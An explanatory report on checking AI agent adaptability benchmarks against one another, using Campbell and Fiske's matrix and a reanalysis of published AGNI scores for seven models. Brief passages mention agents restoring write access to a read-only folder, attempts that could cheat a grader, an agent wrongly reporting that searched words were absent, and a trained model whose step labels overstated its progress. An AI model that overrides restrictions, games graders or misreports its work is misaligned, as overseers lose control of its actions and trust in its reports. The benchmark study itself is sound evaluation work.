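# Checking AI adaptability tests against one another when real-world outcomes are missing

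## Validating an adaptability test when there is no outcome to check it against

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. At each step, it reads the current state of its environment, chooses an action and receives the result. Developers use agents to write software, run analyses and operate other programs, often in settings that change without notice. For example, a tool may return its answers in a new format, or a file may have moved. Adaptability is an agent's ability to notice that conditions differ from what it assumed, revise its plan and still reach the goal. Researchers have built several tests that score agents on this ability, usually by changing something in the environment without telling the agent.

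In an example from *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to produce a file and saves it in a folder called /workspace, because folders of that kind normally accept new files. The testers make the folder read-only but leave the instruction and the grading script unchanged, so the agent passes only if it discovers the obstacle and gets around it, for instance by restoring write access.

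Suppose a developer has put ten agents through two adaptability tests, and one agent comes second on one test and seventh on the other. The developer wants to know which result to trust, and whether either predicts how the agent will handle a real obstacle in a customer's system. The direct way to find out is to compare both sets of scores with an outcome criterion, an accepted record of real results used to check a test's scores. Here it would be a log of how each of the ten agents handled obstacles that nobody had staged.

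Such a log rarely exists. Even a busy deployment produces only a few serious cases, and a new model has no history before release, when the developer most needs one. An incident is evidence about one agent in one set-up, but the other nine never faced the same obstacle, so it can't be used to compare them. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, point out that users decide what to tell an agent, how long to let it run and which model to put inside it, so a score from one configuration may not carry over to another user's. A deployment record would have the same weakness.

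Cronbach and Meehl (1955) discussed this problem for psychological traits such as anxiety and rigidity in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. The obvious criterion for these traits, a psychiatrist's rating, could easily be no better than the test it was supposed to judge. An incident log might also be a poor criterion, since people tend to record the obstacles that caused visible trouble and miss the ones an agent handled quietly. Cronbach and Meehl also noted that a poor criterion can still be a starting point. People first judged temperature by touch. Thermometers roughly agreed with touch but were more consistent, and they eventually replaced it as the standard.

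Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, carry this way of thinking over to AI. They separate things a tester can observe directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular textbook, from constructs, which are abstract and need indirect evidence. Adaptability is a construct. They then list five kinds of validity, each with its own question:

- Content validity: do the test's tasks cover the relevant cases?
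- Criterion validity: do the scores go together with an accepted standard, either one available now or a later outcome?
- Construct validity: does the test capture the intended ability, and only that?
- External validity: do the results hold in other settings?
- Consequential validity: what happens in the world when people use and act on the scores?

Construct validity includes two checks that need no outcome criterion. Convergent validity is agreement between different tests that should measure the same thing. Discriminant validity is evidence that a test's results differ from those of tests of other things as much as they should. How much evidence a developer needs depends on the claim. If an agent passes a test with read-only folders, the developer needs little more evidence to claim that it recovers from read-only folders, but much more to claim that it is adaptable.

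### How two tests come to agree

Both checks start from a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores for the same agents rise and fall together. A correlation of 1 means the scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation. Rank correlation replaces each score with the agent's place in the order, then computes an ordinary correlation on those places. Charles Spearman recommended the idea in 1904. *Charles Spearman* (Revelle, 2014) explains that one extreme score distorts a rank correlation less than an ordinary one. If five agents place 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one test and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on the other, the rank correlation is 0.8.

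A correlation also depends on reliability, which is how consistently a test gives the same result when repeated, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents' results vary between runs. Wiedmann and colleagues gave a coding agent four scientific tasks and ran each task five times under each of 432 configurations. In 42% of cases, the repeats differed on whether the agent finished at all. They concluded that comparing configurations takes about five runs of each.

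So part of any score is chance. The rest has two sources, and a simple model keeps them apart:

score = trait + method + error

The trait is what the test's makers want to measure. The method is how they measure it, including the type of task, the scoring rule and the harness, which is the software that supplies the model's observations, memory and tools. Error is whatever changes from one run to the next. The method term is what a particular agent gains or loses from the way the test works. If a clumsy harness lowers every agent's score by ten points, the correlation does not change. If it lowers some agents' scores by twenty points and leaves others unaffected, it produces score differences unrelated to adaptability, called method variance.

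Suppose, for illustration, that the trait accounts for 40% of the variance in each test's scores, method for 30% and error for 30%, and that these parts are unrelated to one another. Two adaptability tests will then correlate at 0.40 if their methods are entirely different and at 0.70 if they share a method. An adaptability test and a test of an unrelated trait will still correlate at 0.30 if they share that method. A developer who sees only the 0.70 would take it for much stronger evidence than the 0.40, although the trait contributes 0.40 to both correlations.

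### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

The standard way to separate these sources comes from Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They called every test a "trait-method unit", a trait combined with a particular way of measuring it, and argued that researchers cannot separate the two using only one method. They proposed measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

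The diagram below contains no data. Its two traits are adaptability and instruction following, and its two methods are terminal tasks and customer-service conversations. In the terminal tasks, the agent types commands into a computer and a script checks the result. Another language model grades the conversations.

| | Adaptability, terminal | Instruction following, terminal | Adaptability, conversation | Instruction following, conversation |
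|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adaptability, terminal** | reliability | | | |
| **Instruction following, terminal** | different trait, same method | reliability | | |
| **Adaptability, conversation** | SAME TRAIT, different method | different trait, different method | reliability | |
| **Instruction following, conversation** | different trait, different method | SAME TRAIT, different method | different trait, same method | reliability |

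Campbell and Fiske called the entries in capitals validity values. They set four requirements:

1. The validity values should be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. This is the evidence for convergent validity.
2. Each validity value should exceed the correlations in its row and column between tests that share neither trait nor method.
3. A test should correlate more highly with another method's measure of the same trait than with measures of different traits that use its own method.
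4. The traits should show the same pattern of relations to one another whichever methods are involved.

Requirements 2 to 4 concern discriminant validity. A two-by-two design cannot really address the pattern of relations among traits, because two traits have only one relation between them. Examining a pattern requires at least three traits.

Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed to beat the correlations between tests that have nothing in common, though they admitted that this standard sounds almost too easy. One of their cases was a test of social intelligence from the 1930s. Three ways of measuring social intelligence correlated with one another at only 0.30, 0.23 and 0.31. On average, they correlated slightly better with tests of general mental alertness, even when those tests used another method. So there was little reason to think that social intelligence, as those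 tests measured it, was a separate trait. An adaptability test for agents could fail in the same way if its scores mostly followed general capability.

Agreement between two measurements is better evidence of validity when their methods differ more. Campbell and Fiske treated reliability and validity as two ends of one scale, with agreement between nearly identical measurements at one end and agreement between very different ones at the other. In their data, 124 first-year clinical psychology students were rated by assessment staff, by teammates and by themselves on 22 traits, including one labelled "adaptable". Staff and teammate ratings of that trait correlated at 0.44, but the staff had seen the teammates' ratings before making their own, so this figure alone would give far too good an impression of validity. Teammate ratings and self-ratings, the pairing that Campbell and Fiske considered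 most independent, correlated at only 0.17, and 8 of the 42 comparison correlations were higher than that.

Researchers now apply the same requirements to AI systems. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) studies language models that play a human user with a given personality, also without an outside standard. Across 360 checks, 99% of the validity values were significantly above zero. Only 79% also exceeded the correlations between measures with neither trait nor method in common, 71% exceeded those between different traits under one method, and 68% passed all three tests. The failures were concentrated in certain traits. Respectfulness passed every time, while creative imagination exceeded the same-method correlations in only 18% of checks. Agreement between two measures was easy to show, but it would have been a poor guide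 to whether they passed the other two tests.

Campbell and Fiske pointed out that researchers can show a trait to be distinct only from the other traits in the matrix. Even if an adaptability test passes every check, including being clearly distinct from instruction following, it could still be measuring persistence or skill with file permissions.

### When the tests disagree

A low correlation is harder to interpret than a high one. Cronbach and Meehl observed that when two tests of the same trait fail to correlate as expected, the fault may lie in either test or in the idea of the trait, and the correlation alone cannot show which. For example, Singh and colleagues count restoring write access to the read-only folder as a successful recovery. Another team might think the agent should respect the read-only setting, and mark the same behaviour as a failure. Both teams could run careful, repeatable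 tests and still rank agents differently, because they disagree about what adaptability is.

For this reason Cronbach and Meehl wanted more than correlations between rival tests. They proposed that a trait gets its meaning from a nomological network, the set of relations with other measures and conditions that theory predicts for it. ("Nomological" comes from the Greek for "lawful", as Trochim notes in *The Nomological Network*.) For adaptability, theory might predict that scores recover when the tester announces the change, or that practice in altered environments raises scores more than the same amount of practice in unaltered ones. Some of these relations must involve something observable, and if the predictions keep failing, the tester has to give up the claim that the test measures the trait. This is demanding work, and Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that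 few psychologists have done it quantitatively, so the validity of many popular measures remains unknown. Research on adaptability in people has used such a network.

### Correcting for unreliability

Disagreement can also have a duller cause. Random error in either test pulls the correlation towards zero, so two noisy tests of one trait may look like tests of different traits. Spearman worked out a correction in 1904. If r is the observed correlation, and r_xx and r_yy are the reliabilities of the two tests, the estimated correlation without random error is

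r / √(r_xx × r_yy)

If two adaptability tests have reliabilities of 0.60 and 0.70 and an observed correlation of 0.50, the corrected correlation is 0.50 divided by the square root of the product of the reliabilities. That product is 0.42 and its square root is about 0.65, so the corrected correlation is about 0.77. The observed agreement was modest partly because measurement error lowered it.

The correction is easy to misuse. Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* warns that it does not make either test better at prediction, that the corrected figure is not suitable for significance tests, and that a result above 1 is a sign that the errors were not random. The correction also does not remove method variance. In the invented example above, repeating a test would reproduce both the trait part and the method part, so its reliability would be 0.70. Two tests with the same method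 correlate at 0.70, and the correction raises this to 1.00, even though three sevenths of what they share is method variance. For two tests with different methods, it raises the correlation from 0.40 to 0.57.

A developer who wants to correlate two tests across ten agents also needs to use the right reliability in the formula, which is how well each test separates agents. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured something different. They ran agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test of assistants that use tools, and calculated what share of the variation in results came from differences between questions and not from the agent's own inconsistency. The shares ran from 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest. These figures are a useful warning about single runs, but they describe how well the test separates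 questions for one agent. A test could do that well and still separate agents badly, or the reverse. Getting the right figure means running every agent on the whole test several times, which is expensive.

The correction also does not help with a small sample. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.50 across ten agents has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.19 to 0.86, which ranges from slight disagreement to close agreement. Correlations also shrink when the people in a study hardly differ on the trait, as Campbell and Fiske warned, and the same will happen when a developer compares only the strongest current agents.

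### How often benchmark authors check

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 reviewers examined 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these articles, 53.4% offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was intended to measure. The standard for evidence was low, since an article could meet it by using real-world tasks or by suggesting that its design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones had. The review also found that 35.2% compared their results with other benchmarks of similar abilities, which could be a starting point for a convergent check, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing scores.

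Evidence about outcomes was much scarcer. The reviewers counted 119 benchmarks as realistic, but only 23 whose authors had compared the results with those from a more realistic setting, as one might compare a model's marks on a medical exam with its usefulness to doctors at work. All these figures are rough. In a sample of 46 articles that two reviewers each read, they agreed on the question about validity evidence only 54% of the time.

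Most of the tests available for comparison with a new adaptability test have not been through any of the checks described here. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) say in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that "few, if any" benchmarks have been properly validated. They therefore compare each benchmark with the whole group that shares its stated purpose, rather than relying on any single comparison.

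## Seven agents on terminal tasks with hidden changes

Singh and colleagues score agents using 345 hidden changes similar to the illustrative read-only folder described earlier. Each change has a pair of terminal tasks, an ordinary one and a copy that differs only in that change. A pipeline named AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection) writes the altered copies. The pairs fall into three sets, and the scores of seven models on all three are public. These scores allow a small trial of Campbell and Fiske's method, because we can check whether the models that cope best with changes in one set also cope best in the others.

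### How AGNI breaks an assumption

One ordinary task asks the agent to read some log files, count the lines containing the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO, and save the counts. AGNI turns a task like this into a pair in six steps, with the OpenAI model GPT-5.5 in every role:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts the ordinary task eight times. AGNI drops the task unless at least one attempt succeeds.
2. GPT-5.5 reads the attempts and lists what the successful ones took for granted, for example that the logs store text in the common UTF-8 format.
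3. It proposes changes that would make one of these assumptions false. A change can affect what the agent sees, what tools it has, what it may do, or how the computer responds.
4. It builds the changed environment and writes a new reference solution. In the example, the logs now use UTF-16, which puts a zero byte between the letters, so an ordinary search for "ERROR" finds nothing.
5. AGNI runs both reference solutions in the changed environment. The old one has to fail and the new one has to succeed.
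6. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task eight times. At least one attempt must succeed, every success must show the agent dealing with the change, and no attempt may cheat the grader.

The instruction and success criterion stay the same, and nothing in the task mentions the change. In one attempt at the log task, GPT-5.4-mini (a smaller OpenAI model) treated its zero counts as suspect, inspected the bytes and decoded the files correctly. In another, GPT-5.5 also identified the zeros as suspicious but repeated the same kind of search and reported that the words were absent.

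A change aimed at GPT-5.5's habits might not affect a model that works differently. Singh and colleagues checked this by counting how often each model used the altered file, tool or command. The models used it in 90.7% to 99.0% of attempts, depending on the model and set, and at most 2.7% of successful attempts avoided it altogether.

### The adaptation gap and what the models scored

The three sets are ET-eval, with 140 pairs based on a collection named Endless Terminals; TB-Lite, with 118; and TB-2, with 87 pairs based on Terminal-Bench 2. Every model made five attempts at each task, using the same harness and at most 32 turns. Singh and colleagues define three measures from the success rates:

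- adaptation gap = success on the ordinary task − success on the changed task
- disclosure gain = success on the changed task when the instruction announces the change − success when it does not
- recovery fraction = disclosure gain ÷ adaptation gap

If an agent succeeds on 90% of ordinary tasks, 60% of changed tasks and 81% of changed tasks when the change is announced, its adaptation gap is 30 points, its disclosure gain is 21 points and its recovery fraction is 21/30, or 0.70.

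Each cell below gives the adaptation gap, followed in brackets by the success rates on ordinary tasks (the base score) and on changed tasks. Because of rounding, a few gaps are 0.1 off the difference between the two rates shown.

| Model | ET-eval | TB-Lite | TB-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 22.5 (97.0, 74.5) | 21.5 (93.2, 71.7) | 9.1 (88.8, 79.7) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.6 (94.5, 61.9) | 25.5 (65.0, 39.5) | 29.3 (75.9, 46.6) |
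| Kimi-2.6 | 18.0 (92.7, 74.7) | 25.3 (83.6, 58.3) | 12.4 (73.8, 61.4) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.1 (89.4, 74.2) | 20.8 (70.2, 49.3) | 12.0 (66.0, 54.0) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 49.2 (78.6, 29.4) | 35.1 (52.7, 17.6) | 14.7 (28.0, 13.3) |
| Grok-4.20 | 36.4 (71.9, 35.5) | 31.7 (48.3, 16.6) | 23.4 (40.0, 16.6) |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 40.9 (64.5, 23.6) | 22.1 (32.4, 10.3) | 14.3 (21.1, 6.9) |

Every model scored lower on the changed tasks in every set, by an average of 30.7 points in ET-eval, 26.0 in TB-Lite and 16.5 in TB-2. Some models also ranked differently on the two kinds of task. GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the ordinary ET-eval tasks, but more than 12 points lower than both on the changed ones. Reversals like this are the main reason to suspect that AGNI measures something beyond ordinary competence.

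### Announcing the change

One prediction in the nomological network sketched earlier was that scores would recover when the tester announced the change. On ET-eval, announcing it recovered 71.7% of the gap on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. The announcement described the change without suggesting what to do about it.

So the prediction held for all seven models. The other 28% or so of the gap remained even when the agent knew what had changed. Some changed tasks are harder, perhaps because the way around the obstacle takes more skill, so the raw gap overstates how poorly agents adapt.

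Singh and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 label each turn of the attempts to find where agents got stuck. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised that something was wrong about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of attempts. GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5% of attempts and found a working new approach in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. Grok-4.20 also repeated failed methods more often, doing so in 40.7% of attempts compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. These results fit the definition of adaptability well, since the two models differed much more in revising the plan than in noticing the problem. However, GPT-5.5 labelled its own attempts as well as those of the other models.

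### A matrix with two traits and three task sets

We calculated the matrix below for this report from the published scores. The two traits are ordinary competence, measured by the base score, and adaptability, measured by the adaptation gap, where a smaller gap is better. The three task sets serve as the methods. All entries are rank correlations across the seven models.

In ET-eval, the models from smallest to largest gap are DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi-2.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Grok-4.20, Mistral-Large-3 and GPT-OSS-120B. In TB-Lite, they are DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.5, Mistral-Large-3, Kimi-2.6, GPT-5.4-mini, Grok-4.20 and GPT-OSS-120B. The squared differences between each model's two ranks add up to 16. With seven models and no ties, the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 16 / (7 × 48), or 0.71.

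| | ET-eval base | ET-eval gap | TB-Lite base | TB-Lite gap | TB-2 base | TB-2 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ET-eval base** | – | | | | | |
| **ET-eval gap** | 0.57 | – | | | | |
| **TB-Lite base** | **0.89** | 0.75 | – | | | |
| **TB-Lite gap** | 0.29 | **0.71** | 0.46 | – | | |
| **TB-2 base** | **0.96** | 0.64 | **0.86** | 0.32 | – | |
| **TB-2 gap** | 0.32 | **0.57** | 0.64 | **0.79** | 0.29 | – |

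The bold entries are the validity values, which compare the same trait across two sets. The diagonal is empty because the published averages do not show how repeatable each model's score is.

Campbell and Fiske's first requirement is that the validity values be clearly above zero. For adaptability they are 0.71, 0.57 and 0.79. With only seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Only the correlation between TB-Lite and TB-2 meets that threshold, and it barely does.

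The second requirement is that each validity value be higher than the correlations between the gap in one set and the base score in the other. ET-eval and TB-Lite fail because the ET-eval gap correlates at 0.71 with the TB-Lite gap but at 0.75 with the TB-Lite base score. ET-eval and TB-2 also fail, with a validity value of 0.57 and a gap-to-base correlation of 0.64. TB-Lite and TB-2 pass, with a validity value of 0.79 and gap-to-base correlations of 0.64 and 0.32.

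The third requirement uses the correlation between gap and base score within each set as the comparison. That correlation is 0.57 in ET-eval, 0.46 in TB-Lite and 0.29 in TB-2. ET-eval and TB-Lite pass this comparison, ET-eval and TB-2 tie at 0.57, and TB-Lite and TB-2 pass. TB-Lite and TB-2 are therefore the only one of the three pairs to pass both comparisons. The base scores pass both in all three pairs, which suggests that the sets measure ordinary competence much more consistently than they measure adaptability.

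Two traits give only one relation on which to check the fourth requirement. Smaller gaps go with higher base scores in all nine combinations, but the correlation ranges from 0.29 to 0.75, so the strength of that relation is uncertain.

### The same models under other scoring rules

A tester could also reasonably score adaptability by success on the changed tasks alone, or by the share of the base score that a model loses (the gap divided by the base score). The table repeats the calculation for both.

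| Score for adaptability | Agreement between sets | Correlation with base score, same set | Correlation with base score, other sets | Pairs that pass requirements 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation gap | 0.57 to 0.79 | 0.29 to 0.57 | 0.29 to 0.75 | TB-Lite and TB-2 |
| Success on changed tasks | 0.93 to 0.96 | 0.79 to 1.00 | 0.82 to 0.96 | ET-eval and TB-2 |
| Share of base score lost | 0.82 to 0.93 | 0.64 to 0.93 | 0.68 to 1.00 | none |

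Success on changed tasks agrees most closely between sets, with the lowest of its three correlations at 0.93, so a developer who looked only at agreement would choose it. But this score also follows the base score closely. In TB-Lite, the seven models rank in exactly the same order on ordinary and changed tasks, so the changes add nothing to what the ordinary ranking already shows about the order. The share of the base score lost has a similar problem, because its order in TB-2 exactly matches the order of base scores in TB-Lite, although the two come from different tasks.

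The conclusion about discriminant validity therefore depends on the scoring rule. One rule favours the pair TB-Lite and TB-2, another favours ET-eval and TB-2, and the third rejects every pair. The models and their attempts are the same under all three rules.

The right rule depends on the claim. Success on changed tasks is probably the most useful of the three when choosing an agent for a system that changes often, because a customer cares whether the agent finishes the job. To claim that adaptability is a separate ability, a tester needs a score that accounts for ordinary competence. Subtraction is a crude way to do that, but with many more models, the tester could control for general capability statistically instead.

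### Why gaps mislead

The first problem is that a low base score limits how large a model's gap can be. In TB-Lite, GPT-5.5 and Mistral-Large-3 have almost the same gap, 21.5 and 22.1 points, but GPT-5.5 lost 23% of its ordinary successes and Mistral-Large-3 lost 68%. Mistral-Large-3's gap could not have exceeded 32.4 points even if the model had failed every changed task, so its third place in the TB-Lite ranking by gap is due in large part to its low base score.

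Subtraction also magnifies random error. Mohiyeddini (2026), in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, gives the standard formula for the reliability of a difference between two scores. With r_xx and r_yy as the reliabilities of the two scores and r_xy as the correlation between them, it is

(r_xx + r_yy − 2r_xy) / (2 − 2r_xy)

The formula assumes that both scores are about equally spread out. If each has a reliability of 0.90 and they correlate at 0.50, the difference has a reliability of 0.80. If they correlate at 0.80, the reliability of the difference falls to 0.50. *The reliability paradox* explains that this happens because subtracting a baseline removes much of the variation between participants, so error makes up more of what is left.

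In the AGNI data, the base scores and the changed-task scores correlate at 0.92 in ET-eval, 0.98 in TB-Lite and 0.97 in TB-2. (These are ordinary correlations, which are used in the formula for the gap's reliability.) At a correlation of 0.97, even if both scores had a reliability of 0.98, the gap between them would have a reliability of only 0.33.

Mohiyeddini also reports the counter-argument that a difference can be reliable enough when both scores are very repeatable and the true changes vary widely. ET-eval may well meet that condition, since its gaps range from 15 to 49 points and each model's changed-task score is an average over 700 attempts. TB-Lite and TB-2 are less likely to meet it, because five of the seven TB-Lite gaps lie within 4.7 points of one another and five of the seven TB-2 gaps lie within 5.6 points. Yet these are the two sets whose agreement passed the comparisons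 above.

A third difficulty affects the correlation between gap and base score, because the gap is calculated from the base score. If luck on the ordinary tasks raises a model's base score by three points, its gap also rises by three points, and the model looks both more competent and less adaptable. Lega, Cattaneo and Costantini (2022), in *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level*, used random numbers to demonstrate this effect, known as mathematical coupling. They generated unrelated "before" and "after" scores for 50 imaginary people and found a correlation of −0.67 between the first score and the change. The expected value in such data is about −0.71.

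In the matrix, coupling lowers the correlation between competence and adaptability, which makes the adaptability test look more distinct than it is. Lega and colleagues describe one remedy, proposed by the statistician Oldham, which is to correlate the change with the average of the two scores instead of with the first score alone. For the seven models, this raises the correlation from 0.57 to 0.75 in ET-eval and from 0.29 to 0.43 in TB-2, and leaves it at 0.46 in TB-Lite. The agreement of 0.71 between ET-eval and TB-Lite then fails the third requirement as well as the second. TB-Lite and TB-2 still pass. Oldham's method can also mislead if random error is larger in one condition than in the other.

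The difficulty of the ordinary tasks also matters. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, on how patients improve from a measured starting point, gives an equation in which the correlation between a baseline and the later change depends only on how strongly the baseline and later scores correlate and how their spreads compare. In ET-eval, the ordinary tasks are so easy that the best four models all score between 89% and 97%. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 12.5 points for base scores and 23 for changed-task scores, so high base scores go with small gaps, at an ordinary correlation of 0.69. In TB-2, the spreads are almost equal, at 26 and 28 points, and the correlation is only 0.08. A tester could therefore make adaptability look more closely tied to competence by using easier ordinary tasks, without changing any agent.

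Psychologists have known about these problems for decades. *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) quotes Cronbach and Furby's advice that researchers interested in gains "would ordinarily be better advised to frame their questions in other ways". It also points out that dividing a gain by the room available for improvement does not solve the problem of scale, because a point at one end of a test may not mean the same as a point at the other. The share of base score lost has the same weakness. Drops from 20% to 10% and from 90% to 45% both count as losing half, but there is no particular reason to think they show the same lack of adaptability.

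### How little seven models can settle

Even with a perfect scoring rule, seven models would be too few to settle most of these comparisons. The approximation used earlier for ten agents gives a 95% interval of about −0.08 to 0.95 for the correlation of 0.71, and about 0.08 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.79. With thirty models, the interval for 0.71 would be roughly 0.48 to 0.85, which would at least rule out weak agreement.

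*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites advice from Perlitz and colleagues to use at least ten models when comparing benchmarks, because results from smaller groups depend heavily on which models are included. Its own comparison uses fifteen. When the true correlation is near zero, the standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) is about 0.27 for fifteen models and 0.41 for seven.

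The correlations in AGNI change substantially when one model is left out. The agreement between the ET-eval and TB-Lite gaps rises from 0.71 to 0.94 without Mistral-Large-3, and falls to 0.54 if either GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Flash is left out instead. In TB-2, the correlation between gap and base score is low (0.29) almost entirely because of GPT-5.4-mini, which has the second-highest base score and the largest gap. Without GPT-5.4-mini, the correlation is 0.71, and TB-Lite and TB-2 would still pass the second requirement, but by 0.06 instead of 0.14.

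Some of the ranks could also easily be due to chance. Kimi-2.6 and GPT-5.4-mini are only 0.2 points apart on the TB-Lite gap. Each model made 590 attempts at the changed TB-Lite tasks, so chance variation between attempts can give its success rate on them a standard error of up to about 2 points. If the two models swapped places, the agreement between ET-eval and TB-Lite would drop from 0.71 to 0.64.

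More advanced methods do not solve the shortage of cases. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* extends Campbell and Fiske's approach by first estimating each trait from several indicators, which reduces measurement error in the matrix, but estimating such a model takes far more than seven cases. Requirements 2 and 3 also involve testing whether one correlation is larger than another, which is harder to establish than whether a single correlation differs from zero.

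### One pipeline behind all three sets

The ordinary tasks come from three sources, but GPT-5.5 found the assumptions, wrote the hidden changes, tried them out and judged the results in all three sets. Agreement between the sets is therefore closer to reliability than to validity on Campbell and Fiske's scale.

Campbell and Fiske argued that a quirk shared by two methods raises all the correlations between them, so a validity value that stands out from the rest is still meaningful. That argument is less reassuring here because the ordinary tasks do not share the pipeline. If GPT-5.5 tends to write changes that certain models handle well, the gaps would agree more across the sets, but their correlations with base scores would not rise. Adaptability would then look like a separate trait even though part of it was familiarity with GPT-5.5's style.

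GPT-5.5 was also one of the seven agents. This could hurt it, because AGNI targets the assumptions in GPT-5.5's successful attempts, or help it, because AGNI keeps only the changes that GPT-5.5 has overcome at least once. Leaving GPT-5.5 out lowers all three agreements between gaps, from 0.71, 0.57 and 0.79 to 0.66, 0.49 and 0.71.

GPT-5.4-mini played a smaller part in building the test. Singh and colleagues used it and the weaker Ministral-14B to sort candidate pairs by difficulty before selecting the final sets. GPT-5.4-mini therefore helped determine which tasks went into TB-2, and it also accounts for much of the apparent separation between competence and adaptability there. It is unknown how its role in task selection affected its gap.

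The instructions for writing the changes are also linked to general capability. According to the prompt, a good change should lower the success rate of "a weaker or less-careful agent". This is a sensible way to avoid trivial obstacles, but some of the correlation between small gaps and high base scores may then come from how the changes were selected and not from the nature of adaptability.

Finally, the models ran with different amounts of reasoning. This is another source of method variance, so the adaptability ranking partly reflects the settings used. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini used a high setting, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Grok-4.20 ran without extended reasoning. When Singh and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on ET-eval at a low setting, its gap grew from 32.6 to 44.0 points, which would move it from fourth place to sixth. Kimi-2.6 had a smaller gap at low effort (17.4 points) than at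 high effort (21.0).

### Training on one set and testing on another

A training experiment can provide evidence that doesn't depend on comparing seven models. If two sets of tasks measure the same ability, training that improves it on one set should also improve it on the other, and by more than ordinary practice would. Singh and colleagues tried this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat what worked.

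Qwen3-8B first trained on 8,000 unaltered tasks with GRPO, a common training method. Its success rate rose from 36.3% to 56.9% on the ordinary ET-eval tasks and from 7.1% to 11.1% on the changed ones, so its adaptation gap grew from 29.2 to 45.8 points. A second method, ECHO, which also trains the model to predict what the terminal will print, raised changed-task success to 26.3%, but the gap still grew to 42.4 points. A developer who used the gap alone would conclude that training had made the model less adaptable, even though it succeeded on more of the changed tasks after training with either method.

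The next comparison kept the number of training tasks at 8,000 but replaced half of them with AGNI's changed versions. In one mix, the training data left out the original versions of the changed tasks. In the other, the model trained on both versions of the same 4,000 tasks.

| Training of Qwen3-8B with GRPO | ET-eval ordinary | ET-eval changed | ET-eval gap | TB-Lite changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
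| Unaltered tasks only | 56.9 | 11.1 | 45.8 | 2.7 |
| Half changed, unpaired | 56.2 | 27.6 | 28.6 | 4.1 |
| Half changed, paired | 59.8 | 29.5 | 30.4 | 5.0 |

On ET-eval, paired training raised success on changed tasks by 18.4 points over ordinary training but success on ordinary tasks by only 2.9, which is hard to explain as a general improvement. This matches the nomological network's other prediction, about practice in altered environments. The test tasks were new to the model, although their changes came from the same pipeline as the training tasks.

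The gains on TB-Lite are much smaller. An increase from 2.7% to 5.0% means solving about six of the 118 tasks instead of three. Qwen3-14B rose similarly, from 2.9% to 5.5%, while its success on ordinary TB-Lite tasks rose from 17.2% to 18.9%. The gap between its two scores barely changed, from 14.3 to 13.4 points, but the share of its base score that it lost fell from 83% to 71%, so here too the apparent size of the effect depends on the scoring rule. Both models improved, as expected, which is mild evidence that practice on one set helps on the other, but their scores were so close to zero that the whole effect comes from a few tasks.

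Singh and colleagues also asked Qwen3-8B to label the purpose of each command, such as inspecting, diagnosing or revising. Training with these labels raised success on changed ET-eval tasks from 29.5% to 37.9%. They then added a reward for trying new fixes after a failure and a diagnosis. The model labelled its next steps as diagnosis or revision after 88.2% of failures, up from 31.5%. However, its success on changed tasks fell to 25.1%, and its commands failed more than twice as often. A test that counted diagnosing and revising would have recorded a large improvement in adaptability even though the agent completed fewer tasks.

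Training agents on AGNI's changes and testing them on changes from a different pipeline would be a stricter experiment, because a gain could no longer be due to the training and test changes sharing a pipeline. *AgentPerturb* (2026) is one candidate for the test, since it was built separately and also measures how far agents' success drops after a disturbance.

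## Separately built tests of failing tools and shifting rules

Agreement between tests from unconnected teams would be stronger evidence than agreement between AGNI's three sets, because those sets share a pipeline. Four such tests appeared in 2026. Each puts agents in a setting that malfunctions or changes, but the teams differ on how an agent should respond.

### Faults that pass and faults that last

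Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, study agents whose tools break. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 270 simulated tools, such as a weather lookup and a flight booking service, and 400 tasks that each need a chain of tool calls. Every task runs once with working tools and once with each of four faults, which combine two distinctions:

- An explicit fault returns an error code. An implicit fault returns data in the right format but with impossible content, such as a negative price.
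- A transient fault affects only the first call. A permanent fault affects every call to that tool.

The agent sees only what the tools return and has 25 steps. It should try again if a fault is transient. If the fault is permanent, it should find another route or, in the 100 tasks that have none, stop and report the problem. The main score is the share of tasks the agent handles correctly. A separate recovery rate counts only the runs in which the agent encountered the fault.

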